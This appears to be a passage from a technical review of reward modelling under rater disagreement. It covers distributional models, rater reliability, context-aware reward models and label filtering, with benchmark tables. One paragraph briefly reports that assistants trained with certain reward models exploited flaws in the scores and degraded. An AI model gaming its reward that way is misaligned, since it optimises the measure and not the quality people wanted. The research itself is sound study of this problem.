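In two invented pairs, response A's mean score is 0.2 higher than response B's. The spread of the difference is 0.3 for one pair and 2 for the other.

| Predicted label | Spread of 0.3 | Spread of 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A significantly better | 0% | 26% |
| A slightly better | 16% | 18% |
| Tie | 83% | 20% |
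| B slightly better | 1% | 17% |
| B significantly better | 0% | 20% |

Raters are nearly indifferent about the first pair and sharply divided about the second. A single score per response can't express this difference.

The study measured how well each model detects divided pairs using AUROC, the probability that the model ranks a random divided pair as more divisive than a random high-agreement one. On MultiPref, the standard model scored 0.46 and the distributional model scored 0.62. On HelpSteer2, a distributional model that predicts the share of raters giving each score from 1 to 5 scored 0.65, compared with 0.49 for the standard model. The distributional models are still weak detectors, since guessing gives 0.5. They predicted which response raters preferred about as accurately as the standard models (66.4% against 66.3% on MultiPref).

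Choices alone also can't determine the size of a spread. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) point out in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* that doubling every mean and every spread leaves all the predicted choices unchanged. They set the scale with two extra labels per response, which record whether it clears a low and a high quality threshold. Suppose the thresholds are 0 and 2, and a response clears them with probability 84% and 16% respectively. The mean is then one spread above 0 and one spread below 2, so the mean and the spread are both 1.

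Fang and colleagues trained four kinds of model on several datasets with repeated labels. The table gives accuracy on RewardBench and on PPE-P, a benchmark of human preferences.

| Model | MultiPref: RewardBench | MultiPref: PPE-P | HelpSteer3: RewardBench | HelpSteer3: PPE-P |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bradley–Terry, majority label | 75.9% | 57.1% | 77.7% | 60.3% |
| Bradley–Terry, share of raters | 71.7% | 59.3% | 79.4% | 60.9% |
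| Mean and spread | 73.2% | 57.7% | 78.7% | 60.3% |
| Mean and spread with thresholds | 80.4% | 58.2% | 83.8% | 61.4% |

Predicting a spread without the thresholds made little difference. Adding the thresholds helped on RewardBench, but hardly at all on human preferences. The thresholds came from an AI judge, so the model may simply have learned some of the judge's knowledge. Training a Bradley–Terry model on the same extra labels would have tested this.

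Training on the share of raters who chose each response had a clearer advantage when Fang and colleagues used the reward models to train assistants. Assistants trained with the majority-label and plain mean-and-spread models soon began to exploit flaws in the scores, and their quality fell. The assistant trained with the share-based model avoided this early collapse. On a different task, detecting sexism in Arabic comments, *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026) found that training on vote shares improved predictions on contested comments but worsened them on unanimous ones.

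### Estimating which raters are reliable

Another approach assumes that each pair has a single "true" preference and estimates how often each rater gets it right. In *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026) alternate between inferring the most likely true preference for each pair, giving more weight to labels from reliable raters, and re-estimating each rater's reliability from how often their labels match those preferences. Pairs on which reliable raters agree count for more in training, and they drop any pair whose true preference seems to be a tie.

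An assistant trained with DPO on MultiPref beat a GPT-4 model 35.6% of the time with majority-vote labels, 36.1% when the pairs on which raters were least confident were removed, and 38.3% with reliability estimates, according to an AI judge that corrects for length.

The gain may not come from knowing the raters. HelpSteer2 has no rater identities, so Huang and colleagues treated each position in the list of labels as one of six "raters", although roughly 1,000 people labelled the data. The win rate still rose from 28.8% to 31.8%. Their method also labelled far more pairs as ties and dropped them (29% on MultiPref and 32% on HelpSteer2, instead of 12% on each), which could explain much of the gain. Dropping the same number of the most evenly split pairs would have been a useful comparison.

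### Reward models that receive the context

If raters disagree because they picture different askers, the reward model needs information about the asker. Pitis and colleagues tested this on their response pairs whose ranking depends on the context. Without context, every model scored about 50%, as the design guarantees. UltraRM, an existing reward model, scored 88% when given the ranking criterion and 77% when given a scenario that implied it. A smaller model that they trained on similar pairs scored 98.5% and 96.2%, about as high as the researchers did when they checked the labels.

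Existing models often ignored the context when it conflicted with their usual judgement. When Pitis and colleagues added an instruction to rate *bad* responses higher, UltraRM still agreed with Chatbot Arena users' preferences 72% of the time, compared with 77% without any context. Agreement fell to 39% for GPT-4 Turbo and 52% for the specially trained model, but it should have been far lower for a model that fully followed the instruction.

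In ordinary use, the model is not given the right context. When GPT-4 guessed a plausible context from the prompt and the two responses for 1,000 Arena conversations, the specially trained model's accuracy barely changed, from 77.2% to 78.1%. Accuracy was 90.9% when GPT-4 wrote the context after seeing which response the user had chosen, but this context leaked the answer. Most of the remaining difficulty seems to be in inferring the context, the second term in Pitis and colleagues' bound.

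A user's past choices can help a model predict their later ones. For five invented users whose choices GPT-4 made, the model matched 53% of choices without a profile, 64% with a profile inferred from two earlier choices, 76% with one inferred from 32, and 80% with the user's actual profile. Real people choose less consistently than an AI model playing a role, so inferring their profiles would probably take more choices.

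*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* tested reward models using real users' personal details. Skywork, an off-the-shelf model, predicted participants' strong preferences 58.8% of the time without the details and 52.9% with them. Given the details, it picked the personalised response 81% of the time, while participants picked it 45% of the time. A small model trained on other participants' choices was right 72.8% of the time, or 67.0% without the features that describe how a response uses personal details. The sample was only 291 pairs, but the results suggest that a reward model needs human data to learn when context should matter.

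### Which remedy suits which instability

| Remedy | Instability it suits | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| More raters per pair | Raters who waver at random | Can't correct a bias that raters share or a question they all misread |
| Dropping close or divided pairs | Near-ties and careless errors | Also removes real disagreement |
| Estimating each rater's reliability | Careless or confused raters | Treats a consistent minority taste as error |
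| Predicting a distribution | Raters with settled but different tastes | Flags a divided pair without settling which response to give |
| Stating the context | Raters who picture different askers | Someone must infer the context of each real user |

Researchers have compared some of these remedies directly. Fang and colleagues tested majority labels, vote shares and distributions on the same data, and Huang and colleagues tested majority labels, a confidence filter and reliability estimates. None of the studies in this section compares stating the context with any other remedy on the same pairs, so it isn't known whether a developer should spend money on describing askers or on hiring more raters.

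Developers who pay for several labels per pair should keep them all, not just the majority. On a nearly even pair, the majority of three labels carries 2.25 times as much information about the score gap as one label, while the three separate labels carry three times as much. Separate labels also show which pairs have split labels, information that distributional models need.

### What filtering throws away

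Filtering labels works best when it removes mistakes. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) used reward models to decide which labels to keep and which to reverse, then asked people to check the decisions. With the two strongest models combined, people agreed with 86% of the kept labels and 92% of the reversed ones. With one older model, the figures were 69% and 57%, so many of its reversals would have introduced errors. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) found that removing pairs where a reward model's preference contradicted the label improved results on almost all benchmarks. But the labels in one of the main datasets came from GPT-4's scores, so the finding is weaker evidence about human disagreement.

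Removing close pairs loses more information than their low agreement suggests. In the Bradley–Terry model, a label's information about the score gap between two responses is *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the probability that a rater prefers the first response. This is 0.25 for an even pair and less than 0.05 when 95% of raters agree, so a developer who keeps only the near-unanimous pairs keeps the labels that are least informative about the gap. The even pairs are useful only if the reward model learns that they are even, which it can do from vote shares but not from majority labels.

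Filtering out pairs that divide raters also changes whose preferences and which topics the model learns from. The raters in the minority on these pairs may share a consistent view. Divided pairs are also more common for certain kinds of request, such as those that both responses refuse in different ways. A reward model trained without these pairs would still have to score refusals, but with little evidence of how people judge them.
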